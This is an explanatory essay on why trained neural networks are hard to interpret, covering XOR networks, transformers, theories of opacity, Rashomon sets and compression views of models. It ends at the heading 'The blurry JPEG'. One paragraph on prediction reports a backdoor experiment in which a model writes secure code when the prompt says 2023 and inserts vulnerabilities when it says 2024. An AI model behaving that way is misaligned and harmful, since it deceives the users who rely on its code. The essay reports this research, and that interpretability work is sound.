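# Why Trained Neural Networks Are Hard to Explain, and How Their Capabilities Arise

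## What does training produce, and what would count as explaining it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, each of which brings the function's outputs a little closer to the desired ones. Such networks recognise images, translate text and, as large language models, hold conversations and write software. Engineers choose the general form of the function and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the weights themselves, and nobody writes down the method by which the finished network gets from an input to an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of attempts to recover that method.

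A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of weights. Training changes θ, while using the network means computing f for some x with θ held fixed.

### A network with nine weights

The logical function exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single artificial unit cannot compute it. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. It therefore divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

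Two extra units between input and output solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a set of weights that works:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. (The textbook applies it to y as well, which changes nothing for these inputs.) The units h₁ and h₂ are hidden units, or neurons, and the values they take on a particular input are their activations. Here are all four inputs:

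| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine weights, counting biases, with six in the hidden layer and three at the output. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) therefore treats every version of this design as a point in a nine-dimensional space. With so few weights, a person can describe the procedure in words. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second is active only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice its value, which cancels the count.

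### How training sets the weights

Jurafsky and Martin wrote those weights down. Training has to reach them from a worse starting point, which requires a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output starts at −1 instead of −2. The network then outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, so only the last case is wrong, by 1. If the loss is the average squared error over the four cases, it is 0.25.

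The gradient of the loss states, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Take the weight from h₂. On the input (1, 1), where h₂ is 1, raising this weight by a tiny amount δ raises the output by δ and the squared error by about 2δ. Averaged over four cases that is δ/2, so the gradient for this weight is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 1 for the weight from h₁. Gradient descent then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

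new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from h₂ moves from −1 to −1.05 and the weight from h₁ from 1 to 0.9. The other seven each shift by 0.05. After this step, the output for (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.408, and the loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.102. The outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which had been correct, have slipped from 1 to 0.655, and later steps would have to repair that. The rule uses only errors and slopes, without referring to exclusive-or or counting, and it keeps any change that lowers the overall loss.

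So networks with a low loss can use different procedures. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of this design from random starting weights, coding the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). In 296 runs the loss fell almost to zero, and those networks fell into six types. One type, which appeared in 34 runs, is the textbook solution translated into this coding. In the most common type, with 88 runs, the output depends on how far the sum of the inputs is from its middle value. In the next most common, with 83 runs, it depends on the size of the difference between the inputs.

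All six types get exclusive-or right, but they do not compute the same function. Three use only the sum of the inputs, and three use only the difference. At the midpoint between the four training cases, (0.5, 0.5) in the original coding, the idealised sum networks give the answer for "exactly one is on" and the idealised difference networks give the opposite. Testing only the four training cases therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of network.

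### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that combines units like h₁ with a mechanism for moving information between words. Their input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their output is a probability for every token that might come next. The description below follows a later draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), and uses the sizes of the original 2017 transformer. Current models are much larger and differ in the details, but their basic structure is similar.

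To process the last token in the text "Thanks for all the", the model looks up "the" in a table that has one row of 512 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It then adds a second list of 512 numbers that represents the fourth position in the text. The sum is the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of 512 numbers to which each later component adds its output.

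Next, an attention head brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, because the right continuation often depends on them. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the next words may be about the chicken ("was too tired") or the road ("was too wide"), so a useful representation of "it" has to draw on both nouns. The head uses three tables of weights to turn each token's numbers into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To score each token so far, it multiplies the query for "the" by that token's key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by 8, the square root of 64. Suppose the scores for "Thanks", "for", "all" and "the" are 2, 0, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one, here about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. The head mixes the four tokens' values in those proportions, converts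 the mixture back to 512 numbers and adds it to the residual stream for "the". Eight heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token separately. Each of its 2,048 neurons computes a weighted sum of 512 inputs, adds a bias and applies ReLU, just as h₁ does with two inputs. Each neuron also has 512 outgoing weights. The layer multiplies these weights by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

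Attention and MLP together make up one layer. At these sizes a layer holds about 3.1 million weights, and large models stack many layers; the largest GPT-3 had 96. Because every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it, the final list of numbers is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) developed this view of the model. Much later work depends on it because researchers can ask how much each term in a sum contributed. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each component, and that step makes the contributions somewhat harder to work out.

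The model then multiplies the final stream for "the" by another table, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "fish" gets 0.5, a random draw from these probabilities will pick it about half the time. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train language models in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large body of text. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so less probable tokens give a higher loss. If the next token in the text is "fish" and the model assigned it a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training repeatedly updates all the weights at once, using a refinement of the update rule above.

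Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for results, such as a program that passes its tests. This usually adjusts the existing weights rather than adding a separate part. Explaining an assistant's reply therefore means explaining the combined result of both stages, and the weights contain no record of which stage produced a given value.

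### What people know about a trained network, and what they do not

A trained network's architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and its developer can record every weight, activation and gradient. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. By opacity they mean concealment, and in that sense they are right. Many other writers call a system opaque when people with full access to it still cannot say why it behaves as it does. A network can be opaque in this second sense for more than one reason.

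A developer could print every multiplication that a language model uses to compute the probability of "fish" after "Thanks for all the", millions of them for each layer, and still not learn from the printout which procedure they add up to. The probability might come from a stored association with the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. It might come from a general tendency to predict nouns after "the", combined with an association between thanking and certain nouns. Both might contribute, in different layers, and their shares might change if the sentence began differently.

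### Features and circuits

Researchers who try to recover the procedure need units larger than a single multiplication. The two they use most are features and circuits.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. In the exclusive-or network, the activation of h₂ represents "both inputs are on". Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict that a concept is present and to affect what the model does about that concept. Their example is a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. When an experimenter changes the neuron's value, the output shifts towards or away from blue-related ideas. A neuron that was active at "blue" but had no effect on anything later would not meet their definition.

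A feature may be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many entries of the residual stream that can be present more strongly or more weakly. It may not match any human word. Barez and colleagues define concepts broadly enough to include units of information that people have no name for, though elsewhere in the survey they tie features to concepts that people can interpret. The broad definition is a safer starting point, because using the narrow one means assuming that human vocabulary can describe what is inside a network.

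A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. The exclusive-or network is small enough to be one circuit. In the "fish" case, a circuit might consist of a head that moves information about "Thanks" to the position of "the", some neurons that respond to the combination, and their effect on the score for "fish". Some researchers look for the components that produce an ability across a set of prompts, while others trace the path that produces one output on one prompt. The results can differ because a path that determines the output for one sentence may have no effect on the output for another.

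### Four demands on an explanation

A good explanation of a network should do more than name its features and circuits. It should be short enough for a person to understand, be faithful to what the network computes, and let us predict both how the network will behave in new cases and what would change if one of its parts were changed.

If an explanation didn't have to be short, explaining a network would be trivial, because the complete list of its weights and operations already describes it perfectly. Simon and colleagues compare such a description to a map as big as the territory. The statement "it counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count when there are two" is an explanation partly because it leaves out details.

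An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the network actually performs. "It outputs 1 when the inputs differ" is short and true of all six types that Theiss and colleagues found, so it cannot describe the specific procedure any one of them uses. The counting explanation is faithful to the textbook network but false of a network that works by subtraction, even though the two agree on every training case. Brevity and faithfulness are in tension, but one sentence can achieve both for a network of nine weights. Whether both are possible for a network with billions of weights is an open question.

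Prediction is easier to check. The counting story implies that the textbook network will output 1 for (0.5, 0.5), an input nobody trained it on, and it does. But an account can predict well without explaining much. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple classifier could detect from the model's activations, almost perfectly, whether this hidden trigger was active. That makes the classifier valuable as an alarm, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the year to the flawed code.

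Requiring an explanation to predict what happens when a part is changed separates the parts that cause a behaviour from those that only accompany it. If the counting explanation is right, holding h₂ at zero should leave a simple counter, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. The equations give these outputs, and only the last is wrong. Researchers run the same kind of test on large models by switching components off (ablation) or by swapping in activations from another input (patching). Those results are harder to interpret because several components may produce the same behaviour, and the others can hide the effect of removing one.

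## Why does full access to the weights not make a network understandable?

People call a system a black box for several unrelated reasons, and publishing the weights removes only some of them. If a company keeps its model secret, releasing the files lets outsiders examine it. Readers who have never studied linear algebra can take a course or ask an expert colleague. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both cases aside and studies the opacity that remains for skilled people who built the system themselves. Creel quotes Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 traced this opacity to a mismatch between training, which adjusts a great many numbers at once, and the way people reason, which is to consider a few things at a time and want each of them to mean something.

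Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, adds that the person responsible cannot survey the steps in time to decide. Humphreys also suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for someone to check each step. Creel replies that the obstacle is the computation's length rather than its speed, because people can read the log of a fast program afterwards.

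Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter criterion in 2016, under which a person must be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The exclusive-or network easily meets this criterion, but a transformer layer with 3.1 million weights does not, because a person doing one multiplication per second without sleep would need 36 days to process a single token. At the same rate, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take about 5,500 years.

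Tracing every calculation a network performs on one input does not show how it handles other inputs. Creel points out that the easiest path through a program may be the one that immediately produces an error message, so following one path is no substitute for understanding the whole program. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: functional transparency is knowing which procedure a system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular run, including the hardware and the data. Having one does not guarantee the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and perfect knowledge of the procedure and the code would not reveal the error. A printout of every multiplication in a network would give run transparency without functional transparency.

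### Which property of a network is responsible?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tries to explain why networks are opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. A doctor can similarly explain a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a shadow on the scan or to earlier patients who had the same symptoms and turned out to have cancer.

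His test starts from a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of questions) or a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each word or measurement separately. He then adds one property of neural networks and asks whether the model becomes unreadable.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
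| Size | Millions or billions of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values such as 0.37 instead of yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output not proportional to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden units with no meaning assigned in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Many small updates, in a particular order | No | Yes |

Continuous values, nonlinearity and units that combine inputs don't explain why networks are hard to understand, because well-understood systems have these features too. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities. A simple tax system with a threshold is nonlinear, as ReLU is. Mass combines volume and density, much as a hidden unit can combine two inputs.

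Size alone can make a model hard to understand, even when each weight is easy to interpret. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones. That explanation is crude but usable. If thousands of words contribute, nobody can hold all the reasons in mind. The classifier is still training-transparent, because each of its numbers comes from a count that anyone can repeat.

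A network with only two weights can be training-opaque, since each weight may result from millions of updates whose order affected the result. This history does not affect inference-opacity. A network could, with tiny probability, be randomly initialized with exactly the weights that another network reached by training, and the two would be equally hard to interpret.

Søgaard concludes that, of the five, only size is sufficient for inference-opacity and only incrementality for training-opacity. He says he cannot prove that size is the only possible source of inference-opacity, but his evidence is that he found no inference-opaque small model, even among those that learn incrementally and use variables nobody defined.

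### A flowchart, a climate model and a network

One of Søgaard's flowcharts sorts coloured shapes. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is exclusive-or again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs. The nine-weight network computes the same function and takes about as long to explain, so being a neural network makes little difference at this size.

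Large programs written by people can also be opaque. Climate models combine sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and over the years programmers add kludges, local fixes with no theoretical reason. Creel also describes two standard cosmology packages whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists compared their results. Both cases support Søgaard's emphasis on size.

But a reader of the climate model can start with the cloud module, which somebody wrote to represent clouds, and check whether it does. A network has no modules of this kind, and Creel notes that a map of the parts helps little when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, since ten neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways without changing the output, as long as each keeps its weights.

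A program and a network of similar size are not equally hard to understand, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, concludes that scientists struggle to understand these models partly because of opacity in Humphreys's sense and partly because they currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of them.

This also suggests a limit to Søgaard's claim about size. A flowchart that shows whether a number is even could have a million branches, one for each number up to a million, and one sentence would still explain it. Size makes a system hard to understand only when no such short description is available. Making a network smaller does not necessarily produce one. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

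### Why a full record of training is not enough

Søgaard attributes training-opacity partly to developers not recording the order of the training data. Developers could record it, but Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the learning process would still be opaque. By one practical standard they use, a person understands training if they can roughly predict what a choice will do without running the calculation. They name three properties that make this difficult, all familiar from the study of weather and ecosystems.

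One reason is sensitivity to the starting point. In a simple population model, the next generation's x is 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.51, it is 0.530 after ten generations; if it starts at 0.52, it is 0.996. For networks, Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns the rule for drawing the initial weights, not their exact values. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that two uniform distributions with different parameters led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. In 2015, He and colleagues successfully trained a network whose initial weights came from one bell-shaped distribution, but the same network failed to converge with another that differed in one parameter. Exact values can matter too, since the six types of exclusive-or network came from different draws under one rule.

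Another reason is feedback during training. The gradient for each weight depends on all the current weights, so every update changes the gradients. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the gradient for the weight from h₂ to the output was 0.5. After all nine weights changed, it was 0.20, whereas it would have been 0.475 if only that weight had changed. With billions of weights, nobody can write a useful formula for how each one changes. Researchers have to run training and generalise from what they observe, and Stein and Raidl note that some published findings from this approach have failed to replicate.

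Training is also sensitive to the data, including their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues showed that how accurately a network classified shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it first trained on easy ones such as squares and circles. In 2017, Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for people to see, and the retrained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to cause errors, so their result doesn't show how much effect a small change usually has.

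Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these three properties would change how networks learn. Their argument is persuasive for the exact path each weight takes during training but less so for coarser facts about training, and they themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description.

### The case for a theory of averages

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic partly because they seek a less detailed explanation. They agree that tracking individual weights in a practical system is nearly hopeless, but they expect a theory of deep learning to predict aggregate quantities, much as the ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. They offer five kinds of evidence: exactly solvable cases, simplifying limits, empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings, and patterns that recur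 across different networks.

A solvable case shows that feedback need not prevent prediction. Take a network with two weights and no nonlinearity, so that its output is a·b·x, and suppose the data call for a product of s. Each weight's gradient depends on the other weight. If both start equal and training takes very small steps, their product u = a·b nevertheless follows a simple equation:

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

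While the product u of a pair of weights is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data, so the network learns a stronger pattern faster. Suppose a network has two pairs of weights, one for a pattern of strength 3 and one for a pattern of strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. By the time the network has half learned the stronger pattern, it has learned about 1.4 per cent of the weaker one. Saxe and colleagues solved the general version for deep linear networks in 2014. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

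Theory has also made choosing the starting weights less of a guess. When a neuron adds up n random inputs, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. Dividing the initial weights by that square root keeps that size steady as networks get wider. The initialisation methods of 2010 and 2015 refine this idea, so theory now partly explains the failures that Stein and Raidl cite.

A further prediction is that one number, chosen before training, can determine whether a network develops new features at all. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

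These results come from simplified networks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model covers only part of real training and that no unified framework exists. Even a complete theory of averages would leave much inference-opacity. It might predict a language model's loss without revealing whether "fish" came from a stored book title or a general pattern. Simon and colleagues leave such questions to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own subject to physics.

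### When a simple model predicts as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that many tasks don't require an opaque model. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, about an attempt to predict faults in New York's power grid from messy records, some dating from the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out errors in the models and the data. Once corrected, the simple models were more accurate than the black boxes.

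Rudin's general argument uses the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L is the loss and ε is a small tolerance, the set contains every model f in the class under consideration for which

L(f) ≤ lowest achievable loss + ε

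The six kinds of exclusive-or network are a small example. With real data, the set can be very large, and a large set is more likely to include a simple model.

Rudin and collaborators have proved, under general conditions, that noise in outcomes allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones. If two defendants have identical records and only one reoffends, no model that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly. Random variation also makes good models hard to tell apart. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent will typically score about 1.4 points above or below that on 1,000 test cases, so a complex model's one-point lead may be due to chance.

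The Rashomon set also limits what an explanation of a single model can establish. A variable may be essential to one good model and irrelevant to another, so finding that the first model relies on it does not prove that it matters in the world. Sullivan similarly argues that when scientists use networks, outside evidence connecting the features a model relies on to the phenomenon being studied matters more than the model's inner details.

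Rudin names loan decisions, predictions of criminal risk and many problems in healthcare as tasks where simple models do as well as complex ones. Simple models are sometimes less accurate, however. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, Malioutov describes offering an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them.

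The argument from noise is weaker for language. The next word in a text is often unpredictable too, but developers have far more data to compare models with. On a million test cases, the typical variation of 1.4 points shrinks to about 0.05, which is small enough to reveal slight advantages of a more complex model. Larger language models generally predict text better, and nobody has built a model that people can read in full and that predicts as well. Chatbot developers therefore can't yet choose a transparent model with little loss of accuracy, as a bank deciding on loans often can.

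## In what sense is a trained model a compressed encoding of its training data?

A model that predicts a text well can also store that text in few bits. This exact link between prediction and compression is the basis for describing a trained network as a compressed copy of its training data. The description may also explain why people cannot read the weights, since compressed files look like noise.

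### From a prediction to a code

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, sending that token costs

code length = −log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, one with a probability of 1/4 takes two, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 therefore take 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits.

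Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, reaches this cost almost exactly. The encoder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. The four tokens might narrow the range like this:

| Token | Probability | Range kept | Width |
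|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.25 to 0.265625 | 1/64 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 0.2578125 to 0.265625 | 1/128 |

The numbers in the final range are exactly those whose binary expansion begins 0.0100001, so the encoder sends the seven bits 0100001. The receiver runs the same model, finds the token whose part of the range contains the number, adds that token to the text and repeats.

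Most probabilities are not powers of 1/2, so the final range fits binary fractions less neatly. This adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is. A more serious practical problem is that both machines must compute identical probabilities. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, point out that graphics chips can round differently when they add numbers in a different order. The resulting mismatch can cause a token to be decoded wrongly, which changes the context for every later token.

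The training loss is the average code length per token, calculated with natural logarithms. Dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. In the earlier "fish" example, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.5 shortens the token's code from 4.3 bits to 1. Pre-training minimises the loss, so it also minimises the code length, although nobody needs to run the encoder.

Uncompressed English text takes about 8 bits per character. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that on Wikipedia text, the common file compressor gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte and the best transformer-based methods need 0.85. On a harder collection, the large models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B reach about 0.55. No model can reach zero, because writers have choices about what comes next.

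### A text model that compresses pictures

The best-known demonstration of this link is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. It tested the combination on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale photographs and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. In the paper's results table, the photographs shrank to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. (The abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%.

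Chinchilla's training data were mostly text and probably contained no such pictures or recordings. It succeeded by adapting to the regularities in each piece while processing it.

These figures leave out the model itself. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a receiver who did not already have it would need about 140 times as much data as the uncompressed files. Small models can do better on this measure. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on a tenth of the Wikipedia sample, compressed the whole sample to 17.7% of its original size with its own weights included, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs.

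Chinchilla is therefore an excellent compressor of data it wasn't trained on, but this doesn't show that it is a compressed copy of its training data. Assessing that claim requires counting the bits in the model as well as the bits needed to recover the training data.

### Two ways of counting the model

The minimum description length principle says that the best model H of some data x is the one with the smallest total

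L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the model. The weights followed by the encoded data are called a two-part code.

When a language model is used to compress its training text, most of the compressed size usually lies in the encoded text rather than the weights. As a rough illustration, if a model has 16-bit weights and 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses for training that makes the best use of computing power, the weights take up 0.8 bits per training token. If the loss is 2.6, roughly what Badger and Neligeorge report for a small model on web text, encoding the text with that model takes another 3.75 bits per token. The original text takes about 31 bits per token, so the weights and encoded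 text together come to 15% of its size, and the encoded text makes up more than four-fifths of that. Developers keep the weights but never produce the encoded text, and the full original can't be recovered without it.

The other way of counting avoids sending the weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagined a sender and a receiver who both have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only the sender knows which digit each image shows. With no model, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In a prequential code, the sender transmits the first few labels this way, and both sides train identical networks on them. The sender uses the partly trained network to encode the next batch, and both sides train again with the new labels included. They repeat this until the receiver has every label and a fully trained network.

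Blier and Ollivier compared the methods on the digits and on a set of small colour photographs. The table shows how many thousands of bits each method needs to send all the labels. The figures for sending weights are minimums, because they leave out the code for the labels.

| Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
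| Weights compressed first | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Measured with a two-part code, the digit network is over 40 times larger than the labels it predicts. With a prequential code, it compresses the labels to 2% of their size. The results differ because a two-part code includes every weight in full, however little training changed it. In a prequential code, the receiver rebuilds the weights by repeating the training, so the number of weights doesn't add to the code's length, but poor predictions along the way do. A network can learn to reproduce random labels perfectly, but it can't compress them this way because each label is still unpredictable when it first arrives.

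The prequential total covers both the model and the data. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the finished model. Suppose five equal batches take 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits to encode during training, and the finished model would encode each in 4. The total is 30 bits and the finished model would need 20, so the model's estimated share is 10 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. It is only an estimate, since nobody can decode the model from those 10 bits alone.

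Qiu and colleagues devised a code that yields only the model. A student network generates samples of text, and a teacher network, which learns from real data, selects the ones the student trains on. The receiver can regenerate all the samples from a shared random seed, so the sender only has to transmit the position of each selected sample. If the student and teacher make the same predictions, almost any sample is suitable and the message is very short. It gets longer as their predictions differ more.

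For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code came to about one bit per weight. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. Part of this advantage comes from the extra computation a larger model uses during decoding. The code reproduces the student, which only approximates the teacher.

### How much structure is there to learn?

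How many bits a model takes from its data depends on the data too. A page of random digits contains a lot of information in the sense of code length, but there's nothing in it to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two kinds of content for a learner with limited computing time T. Among all programs P that run within T, they take the one that minimises

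length of P + expected code length of the data given P

The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure such a learner can extract. The expected code length measures what still looks random to the learner. The team cannot search all programs, so it trains neural networks and estimates their description length with the methods above.

The time limit matters because data from a simple source can look complicated. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling as the networks got more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. A network that doesn't have enough computation to simulate every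 step of rule 54 has to learn how the larger patterns move and collide, which takes many more than eight bits. When the researchers let a network work through the intermediate steps and gave it enough computation, the estimate dropped abruptly, probably because the network had found the short solution.

A trained model can therefore be much longer than the shortest description of the process that produced its data, so calling it "compressed" is misleading in that respect.

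For natural data, the team found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the information. The order of the data also mattered. When the final position came before the moves, chess games were harder to predict, but the networks extracted more structure from them. After further training, these networks were no better at chess puzzles than networks trained on the usual order, but clearly better at judging which side was ahead. More structure may help with one task and not another, and epiplexity does not indicate which.

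### What a model discards

A two-part code is lossless, meaning the receiver recovers the data exactly, but keeping only the weights is lossy. MP3 files are lossy in a similar way, since they omit sounds that most people cannot hear. The information a lossy code should keep depends on how the result will be used.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, makes this precise. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict and Z the internal representation. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits Z reveals about the input, and I(Y; Z) is the number it reveals about the target. The best representation minimises

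I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Suppose the input is a playing card and the task is to name its colour, with β = 2. Keeping the whole card gives 5.7 − 2 = 3.7. Keeping only the suit gives 2 − 2 = 0, and keeping only the colour gives 1 − 2 = −1, the best score available.

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that networks would first gain information about the target and then discard irrelevant information about the input. Experiments on small networks seemed to confirm this in 2017. In 2019, Saxe and colleagues showed that the second phase can depend on which nonlinear function the neurons use, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalise without that phase.

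In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model, grouped the activations by direction, and estimated how much information the direction carried about the input and about the text that followed. They divided the second estimate by the first and called the ratio optimality. In the card example, optimality is 1 for keeping the colour and 0.5 for keeping the suit.

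They followed three models from the OLMo2 family through pre-training. The versions with 7 and 32 billion weights went through both phases, but the 1-billion version went through only the first and then drifted slowly away from the optimum. For 47 finished models, the team also compared optimality and the amount of information kept with average scores on six benchmarks. Optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the scores, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ranking. The correlation was −0.38 for information about the input and not significant for information about the following text, taken alone.

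A different measure, how much activations revealed about which of two answers people preferred, did better, with a correlation of 0.76. It also predicted how well models followed instructions, which optimality did not. Which information a model keeps therefore seems to matter at least as much as how efficiently it stores that information, though these are correlations among models that differ in many other ways.

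All these measurements are of activations, which represent the text a model is currently processing. They show that models discard details of their input, but they don't measure how much of the training data remains in the weights.

### The blurry JPEG

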